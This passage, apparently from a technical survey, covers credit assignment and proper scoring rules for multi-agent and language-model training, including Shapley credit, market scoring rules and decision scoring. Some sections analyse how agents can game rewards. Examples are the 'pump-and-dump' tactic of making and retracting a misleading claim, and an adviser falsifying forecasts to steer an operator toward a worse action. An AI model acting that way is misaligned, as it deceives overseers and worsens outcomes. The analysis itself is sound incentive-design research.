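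With Qwen3-8B, SHARP averaged 32.56 points across four sets of questions, compared with 30.81 for MATPO, a method that gives every agent the same reward. On MuSiQue, the set that also supplied the training questions, SHARP scored 50.76 and MATPO scored 47.00. Crediting only the planner gave 47.60, and crediting only the workers gave 48.00. The MuSiQue test had 200 questions, so each score has a standard error of about 3.5 points, and the 0.4-point difference is too small to establish which role's credit matters more. Computing the credit for every worker nearly doubled the time per training batch, from 684 to 1,345 seconds.

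The share of worker calls that harmed the answer fell from 5.48% to 4.40%, and the share that helped rose from 11.03% to 12.96%. For more than 80% of calls, removing that call alone still made no difference. Some were probably useless, but others may have been redundant with other calls, and leave-one-out credit is zero in both cases.

Whether a worker counts as harmful also depends on the answer key. One question asked which party held the governorship of Virginia in 1781. A worker correctly reported that formal parties did not yet exist. Without that report, the planner answered "Democratic-Republican". The study presents this worker as an example of a harmful one, which implies that the key contained the anachronistic answer.

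*Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Collaboration* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) introduces CCPO, a method that trains a pair of models. A Thinker writes reasoning, and a Solver reads it and gives the answer. The Thinker's credit is the pair's result minus the Solver's result when it works alone. Removing the Solver would leave no answer, so its credit combines the pair's result with its own result alone.

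The method scores the Thinker by its leave-one-out value instead of its Shapley value, but this makes little difference. The Thinker can't produce an answer alone, so its Shapley value is always half its leave-one-out value, and both values rank its reasoning in the same order.

CCPO did better than a shared reward on MATH500 for all four models in the main experiment, by 1.0 to 2.2 percentage points. On AMC23, which has only 40 problems, the difference ranged from a gain of 15 points to a loss of 12.5. When a different training algorithm was used, one model solved 84.4% of MATH500 with CCPO and 87.0% with a shared reward. These were single training runs, and CCPO used extra computation, so the results are only weak evidence that CCPO assigns credit better.

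Removing the Thinker after training shows how much it contributes. Accuracy on MATH500 fell from 61.0% to 56.4% for the smallest model tested, but only from 77.6% to 76.0% for a larger one. An operator using the larger model would have to decide whether a 1.6-point gain justifies running a second agent on every problem.

### Search queries that compete

CASI calculates full Shapley values for a search-advertising system at Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social media company. A language model turns a user's search into five queries, and each query retrieves a set of advertisements. The system merges the sets, ranks the advertisements and runs an auction. It observes one result for all five queries.

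Queries in such a system often substitute for one another. In an example from Cheng and colleagues, two queries find advertisements worth 10 and 9 for a single slot. Together they are worth 10, because only the better advertisement appears. Their leave-one-out values are 1 and 0, and their Shapley values are 5.5 and 4.5.

To find out how common this is, the team replayed the auction for 1,200 requests, testing all 31 possible groups of each request's five queries at least three times, for a total of 117,800 replays. In 64.4% of pairs, the two queries were worth less together than the sum of their separate values, and in only 7.4% they were worth more. Adding queries sometimes reduced the value to nothing. Of the 330 requests where all five queries together produced nothing, 103 had a smaller group that produced something.

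Replaying every group during training would take too long, so CASI stores what each query retrieved and uses a faster evaluator to predict the value of each group. It calculates Shapley values from these predictions and raises or lowers each query's training score accordingly, without changing the five queries' average score.

The researchers used cosine similarity to compare these credits with Shapley values from the replays. Cosine similarity is 1 when two sets of credits have the same proportions and about 0 when they are unrelated. The simplest rule in the comparison credits each query with its predicted value alone.

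| Credit rule | Evaluator used in training | Evaluator that re-ranks each group |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley value (CASI) | 0.424 | 0.601 |
| Value alone | 0.388 | 0.603 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.227 | 0.280 |

CASI led the simple rule by 0.036 (95% confidence interval 0.004 to 0.068) with the training evaluator. It had no lead with the evaluator that re-ranked the advertisements for each group, even though using Shapley values as the reference favours it. Switching to that evaluator also raised both rules' scores by far more than the gap between them.

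Leave-one-out credit did badly because it uses only the comparison that the evaluator predicts worst. When adding a fifth query to the other four changed the value, the training evaluator correctly predicted the direction of the change only 54% of the time, compared with 63% when adding a second query.

The researchers then trained the model five times with each of three kinds of score and replayed the auction on 1,000 new requests. The average value was 66.7 with CASI, 55.0 with the simple rule and 43.3 when all five queries got the same score. The average was 60.3 before this training, so the other two methods made the model worse.

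In a seven-day randomized test on 10% of live traffic, the CASI-trained model increased advertiser value, the main business measure, by 3.51% over the existing system. The test did not include a model trained with a simpler rule for dividing credit, so it does not show how much of the gain came from Shapley values.

### Separating the agent's choices from luck

CASI takes the set of queries as given. In a run with many steps, an early action changes later situations, and chance affects what happens in them. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (Li, Lee and Bareinboim, 2026) treats the actions in one run as the members of the team. Shah's Causal Agent Replay also divides credit among steps with Shapley values, but this method reuses the random events of the recorded run.

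To value a group of actions, the method replaces them with actions drawn from a baseline policy and subtracts the new outcome from the recorded one. The simulator repeats the recorded chance event wherever the new run reaches the same situation and takes the same action as the recorded run, and draws a new one everywhere else.

In one test problem, the agent first chooses between two branches. On the skill branch, its last action decides whether it succeeds. On the luck branch, a coin flip decides the result immediately, and the agent's later actions have no effect. Suppose the agent makes both choices at random, and the baseline is the same random policy.

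If a run on the luck branch succeeds, the last action gets no credit, because replacing it while keeping the same coin flip doesn't change the outcome. If the re-run flipped the coin again, it would fail half the time, and the last action would get +0.5 on average for luck.

On the skill branch, replacing a successful last action with a random one lowers the expected outcome by 0.5 if the branch stays the same. If the method has already replaced the choice of branch, the run moves to the luck branch half the time, so replacing the last action lowers the expected outcome by 0.25. The last action's Shapley value is the average of these two decreases, 0.375.

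The scores still depend partly on luck. Choosing the luck branch scores +0.25 after a good coin flip and −0.25 after a bad one, and these cancel out only over many runs.

The researchers used these credits to train agents on a 100-step version of the problem. When they added a lot of noise to the rewards, these agents learned the right choice more reliably than agents trained with the older methods they tested. Without the noise, several older methods did as well or better. On another task, which required up to 25 correct actions in a row, only the new method worked beyond ten steps. It needed fewer episodes but simulated 16 extra runs for each episode, so it did not save computation.

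The choice of baseline can greatly change how much credit each action gets. In a small maze, an agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal, which takes 13 steps. If the baseline is a random policy, nearly every step gets similar credit. But if the baseline is a policy that walks straight towards the goal and ignores walls, the steps after the door get almost no credit, because that policy would have taken them too. All of these tests used small simulated environments, and none used language-model agents.

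### Effects that pass through other agents

An action can affect the outcome directly, by changing the environment, or indirectly, by changing what other agents do next. Triantafyllou and colleagues separate these two effects in a simulation of a clinician and an AI treating a patient with sepsis. In one run, the clinician accepted the AI's advice at step 10 and the treatment failed. The researchers estimate an 82% chance that it would have succeeded if the clinician had chosen a different drug treatment instead of mechanical ventilation.

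They first keep the original treatment at step 10 but have the clinician and the AI act afterwards as they would have after the alternative treatment. This raises the chance of success from 0 to about 0.374. Changing the treatment at step 10 as well adds the remaining 0.446. So 45.6% of the effect passes through the later decisions of the clinician and the AI, and 54.4% through the patient's condition.

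The order of these steps affects how credit is split. If some later decisions help only after the new treatment, this procedure attributes the gain from combining them to the patient's condition, whereas changing the treatment first would attribute it to the later decisions.

Shapley values then divide the 45.6% between the two decision-makers. The researchers tested this division on 8,728 alternative actions from 600 failed treatments. The sum of the clinician's and the AI's separate effects differed from their combined effect by as much as 95%, while the Shapley values always added up to the combined effect. The simulated clinician's share shrank as the clinician's trust in the AI increased.

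The division could help people judge blame. In the example run, a clinician might reasonably be expected to foresee the effect on the patient and their own later choices, but not how an unfamiliar AI would respond. Excluding the AI's part would leave the clinician with 73.5% of the blame.

All of these numbers depend on a causal model that data alone can't confirm, because different models can fit the same records and still give different results for what would have happened in a particular run. The researchers assume that the sources of chance are independent and restrict how chance can change an outcome when an action changes. They acknowledge that real systems often violate such assumptions.

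The method also gives no credit to agents that act only through others. In a second experiment, a language model served as the planner, telling two simulated robots which objects to deliver. The researchers made one robot pick up a different object, and the planner responded by sending that robot to a different destination. The planner's share of the effect was still zero, because only the robots could change the environment. In a team that communicates through text, a planner whose instructions changed everyone else's work could also score zero.

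## Paying forecasts for what they add, with proper scoring rules

An agent can contribute to a team by forecasting as well as by acting. For example, it might read a half-finished run and report a 70% chance of success. A team that rewards such forecasts needs a rule under which honest ones earn the most. The team should also reward a forecast only for what it adds to what the team already knew.

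### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule turns a forecast and an outcome into a number. Dawid and Musio (2014), in *Theory and Applications of Proper Scoring Rules*, call a rule proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. The rule is strictly proper if any other report gives them a worse expected score.

Some simple rules fail this test. Suppose a forecaster's score is the probability it gave to whatever happened, so a forecast of 0.7 scores 0.7 on success and 0.3 on failure. A forecaster who believes the probability of success is 0.7 expects to score 0.58 by reporting 0.7 (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), but 0.7 by reporting 1. A rule that gives 1 point for assigning more than 50% to what happened, and 0 otherwise, is proper but not strictly proper, because this forecaster would do equally well by reporting 0.51 or 0.99.

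The Brier score and the logarithmic score are both strictly proper. For a forecast p and an outcome x, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure, they are:

Brier: S(p, x) = −(p − x)²

Logarithmic: S(p, x) = ln p on success and ln(1 − p) on failure

Higher is better for both scores, but many researchers leave out the minus sign in the Brier score, so that lower is better.

The proof for the Brier score is short. If the forecaster believes that the chance of success is q, the expected squared error of reporting p is

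q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = p² − 2pq + q = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The last term does not depend on the report, and (p − q)² is zero only when p equals q. A forecaster therefore gets the best expected score by reporting honestly, and misreporting worsens that score by (p − q)².

Under the logarithmic score, misreporting lowers the expected score by q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)), which is also zero only when p equals q. This loss grows much faster than the Brier loss as the report approaches 0 or 1. A forecaster who believes 0.7 but reports 0.99 loses 0.08 on average under the Brier score and 0.78 under the logarithmic score. A forecast of 0 for something that then happens scores minus infinity, so evaluators often limit how close to 0 or 1 a forecast can be.

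Both results assume that forecasters care only about their expected score and that the forecast does not affect the outcome. Forecasts that change the decision need different scoring rules.

### Paying for the change in a forecast

A forecaster who copies a public forecast gets the same score as the person who worked it out. The economist Robin Hanson's market scoring rule avoids paying for copies. The team keeps one current forecast, which anyone may replace. After the run ends, whoever moved the forecast from p to q receives

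S(q, outcome) − S(p, outcome)

The reporter can't change the second term, so someone who reports only once does best by moving the forecast to what they believe. A reporter who leaves the forecast unchanged earns nothing.

Suppose a monitoring agent watches the bug-fixing agent, whose chance of success is 0.49 before it acts. After seeing the first action, the monitor correctly updates the forecast. With the logarithmic score, its payments are:

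| First action | New forecast | Payment on success | Payment on failure | Average payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduce the bug | 0.70 | +0.36 | −0.53 | +0.09 |
| Patch from the error message | 0.40 | −0.20 | +0.16 | +0.02 |
| Rewrite the module | 0.10 | −1.59 | +0.57 | +0.35 |

The monitor earns the most for reporting the most harmful action, because that report changes the forecast most. Under the Brier score, its average payment equals the square of the action's advantage, so it earns 0.044 for reporting that the agent reproduced the bug and 0.152 for reporting the rewrite. Squaring removes the sign, so the payment measures how much the report improved the prediction, regardless of whether the action helped or hurt the outcome. If a team paid the bug-fixing agent this way, the agent would earn more for the harmful rewrite than for the useful step of reproducing the bug.

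Payments to successive reporters telescope: the intermediate terms cancel when the payments are added. Suppose a second monitor moves the forecast from 0.70 to 0.95, and the run succeeds. The first monitor earns ln(0.70/0.49) = 0.36 and the second earns ln(0.95/0.70) = 0.31. Together they earn ln(0.95/0.49) = 0.66, the same as one reporter who had moved the forecast all the way. However many people report, the team pays at most 0.71 in total, the payment for moving the forecast from 0.49 to certainty in a run that succeeds.

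### Scoring forecasters against a market

*Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026), a benchmark for AI forecasters, applies the same subtraction to a public market. Agents forecast yes-or-no questions from the prediction market Polymarket, and each commits to its forecasts before a deadline without seeing its competitors' forecasts. An agent's Alpha Score is the market's average squared error minus the agent's own, where the market's forecast is its price at the deadline.

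If the market price is 0.60 and an agent forecasts 0.80, the agent scores 0.16 − 0.04 = +0.12 when the event happens and 0.36 − 0.64 = −0.28 when it doesn't. If the true probability is 0.80, the agent averages +0.04. An agent that copies the market scores zero. The score is proper as long as the agent can't influence the price. Unlike a market scoring rule, this score gives full credit to every agent with the same insight, because it compares each agent with the market rather than with the previous agent.

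Trading profit is a less direct measure because it also depends on the size and timing of bets. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov cite a 57-day trial in which language models traded with real money. All of them lost between 16% and 30.8% on the exchange Kalshi, while losses on Polymarket averaged 1.1%.

It takes many questions to detect a small advantage over a market. If the true probability is q, the market price is b and the agent's forecast is p, the variance of the score on one question is 4q(1 − q)(b − p)². Nechepurenko and Shuvalov assume that each event has about a 50% chance of happening and that the agent's forecast typically differs from the market price by 0.15. Detecting a true advantage of 0.02 with 80% probability then takes about 350 resolved questions, and detecting 0.01 takes about 1,400.

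The leaderboard in their study is simulated, and the real model names on it are only placeholders, but it illustrates the sample-size problem. Three simulated agents based their forecasts on the true probabilities, yet after about 350 questions their advantages of 0.003 to 0.005 were still too small to distinguish from luck.

### Why the order of reports matters

A market scoring rule pays for how much a report improves the current forecast, so the same information can earn very different amounts depending on when it is reported. *Informational Substitutes* (Chen and Waggoner, 2017) analyzes how this affects traders' behaviour.

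Suppose two code reviewers both know whether a patch works, while the public forecast is 0.5. With the logarithmic score, the first to report earns ln 2 = 0.69 and the second earns nothing. Now suppose one agent knows which version of a library the server runs, and another knows which version the patch needs. Each is equally likely to be the old or the new version, and the patch works only if the two match. If each agent publishes what it knows along with its forecast, the first to report leaves the forecast at 0.5 and earns nothing. The second can then work out whether the patch works and earns 0.69. Shapley values, which average over both orders, would give each agent half of the 0.69 in both cases.

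Chen and Waggoner call pieces of information substitutes if each is worth less to someone who already has the others, and complements if each is worth more. They prove that traders whose information consists of strict, strong substitutes rush to report it in every equilibrium, while traders with strict, strong complements delay as long as possible. The reviewers would therefore hurry, but the two agents with library information would each wait for the other, and a team with a deadline might hear from them too late.

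"Strong" means that the condition also holds for partial or noisy versions of the information. This matters because agents can choose to reveal only part of what they know. In an example from Chen and Waggoner, two traders both know one fact, and each holds half of another. If the shared fact is worth slightly more than the split one, the traders' complete information counts as substitutes. But a trader could rush to report the shared fact and still hold back its half of the other.

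Changing the scoring rule can change whether pieces of information are substitutes, because their value depends on the rule. Chen and Waggoner find, however, that a designer generally can't choose a rule that makes any given set of information substitutable. Collecting all the reports at the same time removes the race to report first, but the team then has to combine the forecasts and decide how to divide the payment.

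### What marginal payment gives up

The obvious payment for a sealed forecast is its leave-one-out value, which is the score of the combined forecast minus the score it would have had without that seller's report. This can encourage sellers to exaggerate. Suppose the operator averages two forecasts, and one seller believes the probability is 0.7 and knows the other will report 0.5. If the first seller reports 0.7, the average is only 0.6. Reporting 0.9 instead brings the average to 0.7 and raises the seller's expected payment under the Brier score from 0.03 to 0.04.

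Vitali and Pinson (2025), in *Probabilistic Prediction Markets with Intermittent Contributions*, explain why this conflict goes beyond simple averaging. They consider four properties of a payment rule:

- Truthfulness: sellers earn the most on average by reporting what they believe.
- Normality: an improvement in one seller's score never increases another seller's payment.
- Budget balance: the payments add up to exactly what the client pays.
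- Anonymity: payments do not depend on who the sellers are.

They build on a proof by Nicolas Lambert and colleagues that, under certain assumptions, a truthful and normal rule must be a sum of separate terms, one for each seller's score. If the rule must also be budget-balanced and anonymous, it can only pay sellers for their individual accuracy relative to other sellers. Marginal contribution depends on how the forecasts interact, so a rule that pays for it has to give up at least one of these four properties. A market scoring rule, for example, gives up budget balance, because its total payout varies with the forecasts and the outcome.

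Vitali and Pinson keep all four and pay for accuracy. Each of N sellers receives this share of a fixed payment:

share = (1/N) × (1 + own score − average score of the others)

Suppose two sellers submit identical forecasts that score 0.96, and a third submits a forecast that scores 0.92 but contains information nobody else has. Out of £100, the first two get £34 each and the third gets £32. The client could drop either of the first two without losing information, but that doesn't affect their pay.

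Vitali and Pinson found the same problem in a test on Belgian offshore wind power. Nine forecasting models acted as sellers and shared £100 a day. One model that received large weights in the combined forecast ranked eighth in total pay. Another earned almost as much as the best-paid model, although for most of the year it had little weight in the combined estimates of the low and high ends of the range. Within each month, the highest and lowest payments differed by only 1% to 3%, which gives sellers little reason to improve. The models did not respond to incentives, so the test shows how the rule divides money but not how real sellers would behave.

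The rule also assumes that every seller is a separate party. As with Shapley values, registering copies can raise a seller's share.

Vitali and Pinson suggest another approach, in which the client pays in proportion to the improvement over its own forecast and Shapley values divide the payment. The total then varies with the value delivered. But a client could pay less by overstating how good its own forecast was, so someone would have to audit that forecast.

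Luo, Pennock and Wang (2026), in *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms*, let the forecasters choose their own weights. Each language model submits a forecast and a wager w, and the wagers become the weights in the combined forecast. A model's payment is

w × (own score − baseline − c × w)

The baseline is a score calculated only from the other models' forecasts and wagers, and c is a fixed positive number. Since a model can't affect the baseline, honest forecasting is its best strategy whatever the others do. If a model's expected advantage over the baseline is A, its best wager is A/(2c), so doubling the expected advantage doubles the best wager. In the older mechanism that Luo and colleagues modify, the best wager was either nothing or the maximum allowed, so it was a poor guide to how much weight a forecast deserved.

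The design gives up budget balance, but the operator's loss has a fixed limit. One version keeps normality but lets a participant guarantee itself a profit whatever happens, while the other prevents this but gives up normality. Both pay a model for doing better than the others rather than for how much its forecast changes the combined forecast. In tests on question answering and forecasting, the method matched the accuracy of centrally learned combinations.

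### Rewarding steps that make the right answer likelier

Trainers can use a change in a forecast to score an agent's steps when they already know the right answer. Dou (2026), in *CIGPO*, trains an agent that answers questions by choosing which documents to read, over at most three turns. A frozen copy of the original model calculates the probability of the reference answer before and after each document. The turn's reward is

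ln(probability after reading) − ln(probability before reading)

This reward is the payment under a logarithmic market scoring rule, with the frozen model as the forecaster and the reference answer as the outcome. If two documents raise the model's probability of the reference answer from 0.05 to 0.10 and then to 0.40, the rewards are 0.69 and 1.39, which add up to ln(0.40/0.05) = 2.08.

These rewards measure relative changes in probability. The reward is 2.30 for a document that raises the probability from 0.001 to 0.01, but 0.59 for one that raises it from 0.50 to 0.90. If the agent answers with the frozen model's probabilities, the second document raises its chance of answering correctly by far more. The agent may also behave differently from the frozen model. In Dou's experiment, the total reward for reading averaged 4.06 in runs with correct answers and still 2.10 in runs with wrong answers.

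Dou trained a 3-billion-parameter model on questions from HotpotQA, which require evidence from more than one document. Its F1 score, which measures word overlap with the reference answer, rose from 0.252 to 0.518. GRPO, which rewarded only the final answer, reached 0.430 and then fell to 0 because every response broke the required format. All attempts at a question then received the same penalty, so GRPO had no differences in reward to learn from.

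The rewards for reading may have helped mainly by preserving such differences, which Dou presents as one of their purposes. The experiment used only two attempts per question, which makes identical scores more likely. The share of exactly correct answers fell from 24.2% halfway through CIGPO's training to 15.0% at the end, even as the F1 score rose.

*InfoMem* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar reward for an agent that reads a long document in pieces and keeps notes in a limited memory. The reward compares the probability of the reference answer given the final memory with its probability given no memory, rather than scoring each update. They average the log probability over the answer's tokens so that longer answers aren't penalized, and they add the reward only in runs that answered correctly. They argue that the score is a less reliable measure of the notes in failed runs, because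 a wrong answer may be due to how the agent used them.

Trained this way, a 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 19.5% on CorpusQA, a test of combining evidence from many documents, compared with 16.4% when the reward depended only on the answer. On LongMemEval, which tests memory of long conversations, it scored 12.8% instead of 10.0%. But every token in the run gets the same reward, so the reward can favour runs with better notes but doesn't show which update improved them.

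### Lowering the probability and then restoring it

An agent can manipulate its score if the trainer scores individual steps and counts increases in probability but ignores decreases. It could write something misleading, retract it, and collect a reward for the recovery. *Stepwise Intrinsic Rewards for Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls this a "pump-and-dump" pattern.

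Suppose the probability of the right answer starts at 0.20.

| Step | Probability afterwards | Signed change | Increases only | Increase over previous maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make a misleading claim | 0.05 | −1.39 | 0 | 0 |
| Retract the claim | 0.20 | +1.39 | +1.39 | 0 |
| Find the key fact | 0.40 | +0.69 | +0.69 | +0.69 |
| Total | | +0.69 | +2.08 | +0.69 |

An agent that immediately finds the key fact earns 0.69 under all three rules. If only increases count, the agent can triple its reward by first making and retracting a claim that lowers the probability, and each repetition adds another 1.39. Signed changes remove this incentive because the loss from making the claim cancels the gain from retracting it, so the total depends only on the starting and final probabilities.

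CIGPO uses signed changes, but it then subtracts the group's average reward per turn and divides by the standard deviation. The changes in a detour cancel exactly only before this adjustment. For example, if the average change is −0.5 and the standard deviation is 1, the detour's two turns score −0.89 and +1.89, which total +1 instead of 0. A detour that adds turns can therefore raise the total score if the average turn makes the right answer less likely. CIGPO allows at most three turns, which limits this effect.

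Wang and colleagues reward a step only for raising the probability above its previous maximum. If ℓ is the log probability after a step and h is the highest value before it, the reward is

g = max(0, ℓ − h)

Each positive reward equals the increase in the highest log probability so far, so the rewards add up to the highest log probability in the run minus the starting log probability. Making the right answer less likely and then restoring its probability earns no reward.

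The rule discards some information that signed changes keep. If the probability rises from 0.20 to 0.60 and then falls to 0.10, the agent still receives ln 3 = 1.10, although the signed changes sum to −0.69. The rule also gives an agent no credit for correcting a misleading search result unless the probability exceeds its earlier maximum, even though the correction made success more likely. Wang and colleagues use a separate reward for the final answer, which can penalize runs that reach a high probability but end with a wrong answer.

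The method adds up the step rewards before training and gives every reasoning token in a run the same score, relative to other attempts at the question. It therefore measures progress step by step but doesn't assign credit that way. With a 3-billion-parameter model, it beat GRPO on all eight tasks, by 2.2 to 11 percentage points on the four text-only ones. These gains can't be attributed to the running maximum alone, because the method also trained the model to imitate its own correct solutions, and each comparison used only one training run.

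### Choosing a proper rule for training

All strictly proper rules have the same best report, but they differ in how strongly they penalize other reports. Suppose an event happens after one forecast of 0.02 and another of 0.05. The second forecast scores 0.06 higher under the Brier score and 0.92 higher under the logarithmic score. For forecasts of 0.50 and 0.60, the differences are 0.09 and 0.18. Training with the logarithmic score therefore rewards a model much more for raising its forecast from 0.02 to 0.05 than from 0.50 to 0.60, while training with the Brier score rewards the second increase more.

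In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained five versions of GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight language model, each with a different strictly proper rule. They trained each version on 7,076 questions about news events and tested it on 965 others. The rules were the Brier, logarithmic and spherical scores and two rules from the beta family. Beta(2,8) puts more weight on errors at low probabilities, and Beta(8,8) on errors near 50%.

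| Training rule | Squared error (lower is better) | Logarithmic score (higher is better) | Calibration error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 0.165 | −0.513 | 0.043 |
| Brier | 0.165 | −0.519 | 0.057 |
| Spherical | 0.168 | −0.527 | 0.054 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.168 | −0.522 | 0.045 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.173 | −0.554 | 0.095 |
| No training | 0.186 | −0.559 | 0.110 |

Calibration error is the average gap between the forecast probabilities and how often the events happened. Always forecasting the test set's overall rate of 28.5% would give a squared error of 0.204. All five trained versions had a lower squared error than the original model, and four of them were within about 0.003 of one another. Calibration error varied more, and the Beta(8,8) version did only slightly better on it than the original model.

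The logarithmic and Brier versions reached almost the same squared error. In a statistical model of the errors, more of the Brier version's improvement came from useful information, while more of the logarithmic version's came from reduced random variation. Turtel and colleagues suggest that steadier forecasts are better when people act on each one directly, and that information is especially valuable for ranking cases.

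Most of these comparisons rest on one training run per rule. When Turtel and colleagues repeated the logarithmic and Brier training with three random seeds, the small differences in overall performance varied between seeds, but the contrast between information and random variation remained. The versions also used different amounts of computation. The version with the longest responses generated about seven times as many tokens as the shortest.

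The training procedure can undo a scoring rule's properness. After subtracting the group's average score, GRPO commonly divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose an event has a 70% chance, and two attempts forecast 0.80 and 0.90. Under the Brier score, the more accurate forecast of 0.80 should do better on average. Subtracting the group's average preserves this. The forecast of 0.90 gains 0.015 if the event happens and loses 0.085 if it doesn't, for an average of −0.015.

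Dividing by the standard deviation turns that gain and loss into +1 and −1. The forecast of 0.90 then averages 0.7 − 0.3 = +0.4, so training pushes the model towards overconfidence. Turtel and colleagues subtract the average but don't divide by the standard deviation, so the scoring rule still determines the size of each reward.

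## Scoring advice that determines the action taken

Proper scoring rules reward honest forecasts only if the forecasts don't affect what happens. That condition fails when an operator asks an adviser how likely each action is to succeed and then takes the action with the highest forecast. Only that action produces an outcome, so nobody can check the forecasts for the rejected actions. The adviser can therefore influence which forecast gets checked.

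Suppose an adviser knows the true chances in the bug-fixing example, and the operator rewards it with the Brier score of its forecast for the action taken. If the true chance is q, an honest forecast scores −q(1 − q) on average.

| Action taken | Chance of success | Adviser's average score |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduce the bug | 0.7 | −0.21 |
| Patch from the error message | 0.4 | −0.24 |
| Rewrite the module | 0.1 | −0.09 |

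The adviser scores best if the operator rewrites the module. It can cause this by forecasting a 0.05 chance of success for reproducing and for patching, and 0.10 for rewriting. The actual chance of success then drops from 0.7 to 0.1, but the operator can check only the forecast for rewriting, which is accurate.

A market scoring rule, which pays only for improving an existing forecast, has the same problem. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a company that will invest in solar or wind power, whichever has the higher forecast chance of profit. The current forecasts are 2/3 for solar and 2/5 for wind, but the last adviser to report knows that solar's chance is only 1/3. If the adviser corrects only that forecast, the company chooses wind and the adviser earns nothing, because it hasn't improved the forecast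 for wind. If it also claims that wind has no chance, the company chooses solar and the adviser earns 2/9 on average. This flaw is present in Hanson's original proposal for decision markets, which has a separate forecasting market for each action and makes no payments for rejected actions.

### Forecasts that change their own outcome

*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) studies performative forecasts, which influence the outcomes they predict. Sometimes no such forecast can be correct. Suppose officials impose social distancing whenever the forecast chance of a large Covid-19 outbreak is above 50%, and the outbreak happens only if they don't. A forecast above 50% then prevents the outbreak, and one of 50% or less lets it happen.

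A conditional forecast, which gives a separate probability for each action, avoids the contradiction. Here the correct forecast is a 100% chance of an outbreak without distancing and a 0% chance with it. Conditional forecasts work if the forecast affects the outcome only through the choice of action. A team of AI agents can easily break that condition. If the bug-fixing agent reads that it has a 90% chance of success and skips its final tests, the forecast lowers that chance. The operator can prevent this by telling the agent which action to take without showing it the forecast.

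Even when a correct conditional forecast exists, the adviser may score higher by giving a different one. Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary scoring rules can't guarantee honesty if the operator might turn forecasts into actions in any way. For example, the operator might take an action whose outcome is hard to predict whenever the forecasts are roughly correct. A workable scheme has to restrict how the operator chooses actions or change what the adviser is scored on.

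### What a recommendation can reveal

Suppose an adviser recommends an action and forecasts its outcome, and the operator takes that action. A decision scoring rule then scores the adviser based on the forecast and the actual outcome. Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Decision Scoring Rules*, call such a rule proper if the adviser does best by recommending the action with the highest expected value to the operator and forecasting its outcome honestly.

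They show that the Brier score is not proper in this sense. For more than two outcomes, they use a version equal to twice the probability given to the actual outcome, minus the sum of all the squared probabilities. Suppose the best action leads to any of m outcomes with equal probability, while another action always leads to the same bad outcome. An honest forecast scores 2 − 1 = 1 for the bad action and 2/m − 1/m = 1/m for the best one. With ten outcomes, the best action scores only 0.1, so an adviser that forecasts honestly still scores higher by recommending the bad action.

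Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that no other way of scoring a full forecast solves this problem. A proper decision scoring rule can give the adviser a strict incentive to be honest about only two things: which action is best and its expected value. It can't give one for the variance of the outcome or the chance of a particular result.

Suppose a bug can end up unfixed, half fixed or fixed, with values of 0, 0.5 and 1. The safe action always leaves it half fixed. The risky action leaves it unfixed or fixed with equal probability, so both actions have an expected value of 0.5.

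Suppose the adviser earned more on average for an honest forecast about the safe action than for one about the risky action. A tiny improvement to the risky action would make it the better choice, but the adviser would still earn more by recommending the safe one. The same problem arises if the risky action pays more, so honest forecasts must earn the same average payment, k, for every action with an expected value of 0.5.

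Suppose the adviser recommends the risky action but falsely forecasts 25% unfixed, 50% half fixed and 25% fixed, exactly midway between the probabilities for the risky and safe actions. If the lie lowers the adviser's average payment by d, it earns k − d. The same forecast would earn k on average if it were true. The average payment for a fixed forecast changes linearly with the true probabilities, so this forecast would earn k + d if the adviser recommended the safe action. If d were positive, an adviser recommending the safe action would therefore earn more by lying than by being honest. A proper rule doesn't allow this, so d must be zero and the adviser loses nothing by lying about the risky action.

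When the only outcomes are success and failure, this limit doesn't matter much, because the expected value is the chance of success. It matters if the operator also wants to know, for example, how likely the recommended action is to delete data.

### Giving or selling shares

Oesterheld and Conitzer show that, apart from some edge cases, every proper decision scoring rule has the form

payment = shares × value of the outcome − price

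The operator gives or sells shares in its project to the adviser. The number of shares and the price can depend on the expected value that the adviser reports, but the adviser's share count can never be negative, because an adviser with negative shares would profit from failure and recommend the worst action.

An adviser that simply receives a 5% share has a reason to recommend the best action but no reason to report its value honestly. Selling shares at a rising price provides that reason. Chen and Kash (2011), in *Information Elicitation for Decision Making*, give a rule that works this way when values are not negative. If the adviser reports an expected value U and the outcome is worth u, it receives

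2U × u − U²

The adviser in effect buys 2U shares for a total of U². If the true expected value is μ, the average payment is 2Uμ − U², which equals μ² − (U − μ)². The last term penalizes misreporting, so the adviser earns the most, μ², by reporting U = μ. That is 0.49 for recommending that the agent reproduce the bug, 0.16 for patching and 0.01 for rewriting. The price of the next share is always U, so an honest adviser buys shares until the price reaches what it thinks a share is worth.

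The rule is an instance of a general result in *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* (Frongillo and Kash, 2012). Suppose the average payment for each report is a straight line when plotted against the truth. Then honest reporting is best exactly when there is a convex curve (one that bends upwards) that each line touches at the point where its report is true and never rises above. Here the curve is μ², and the line for a report of U is 2Uμ − U², which touches the curve at μ = U.

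Chen and Kash also claim that their rule gives a strict incentive to forecast the whole distribution of outcomes for the chosen action. This is true for two outcomes but not for three or more, because the payment depends on the forecast only through U. The safe action above and the risky one both give U = 0.5, so confusing their distributions doesn't change the adviser's payment.

Oesterheld and Conitzer extend the result to several advisers. If any adviser might know anything about the actions, none can be allowed to bet against the project. In ordinary prediction markets, by contrast, traders can profit by correctly predicting failure.

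### From shares to marginal impact

An adviser with shares earns money when the project succeeds, even if the operator would have taken the same action without advice. To pay for marginal impact, the operator can subtract a baseline:

payment = share × (value of the outcome − baseline)

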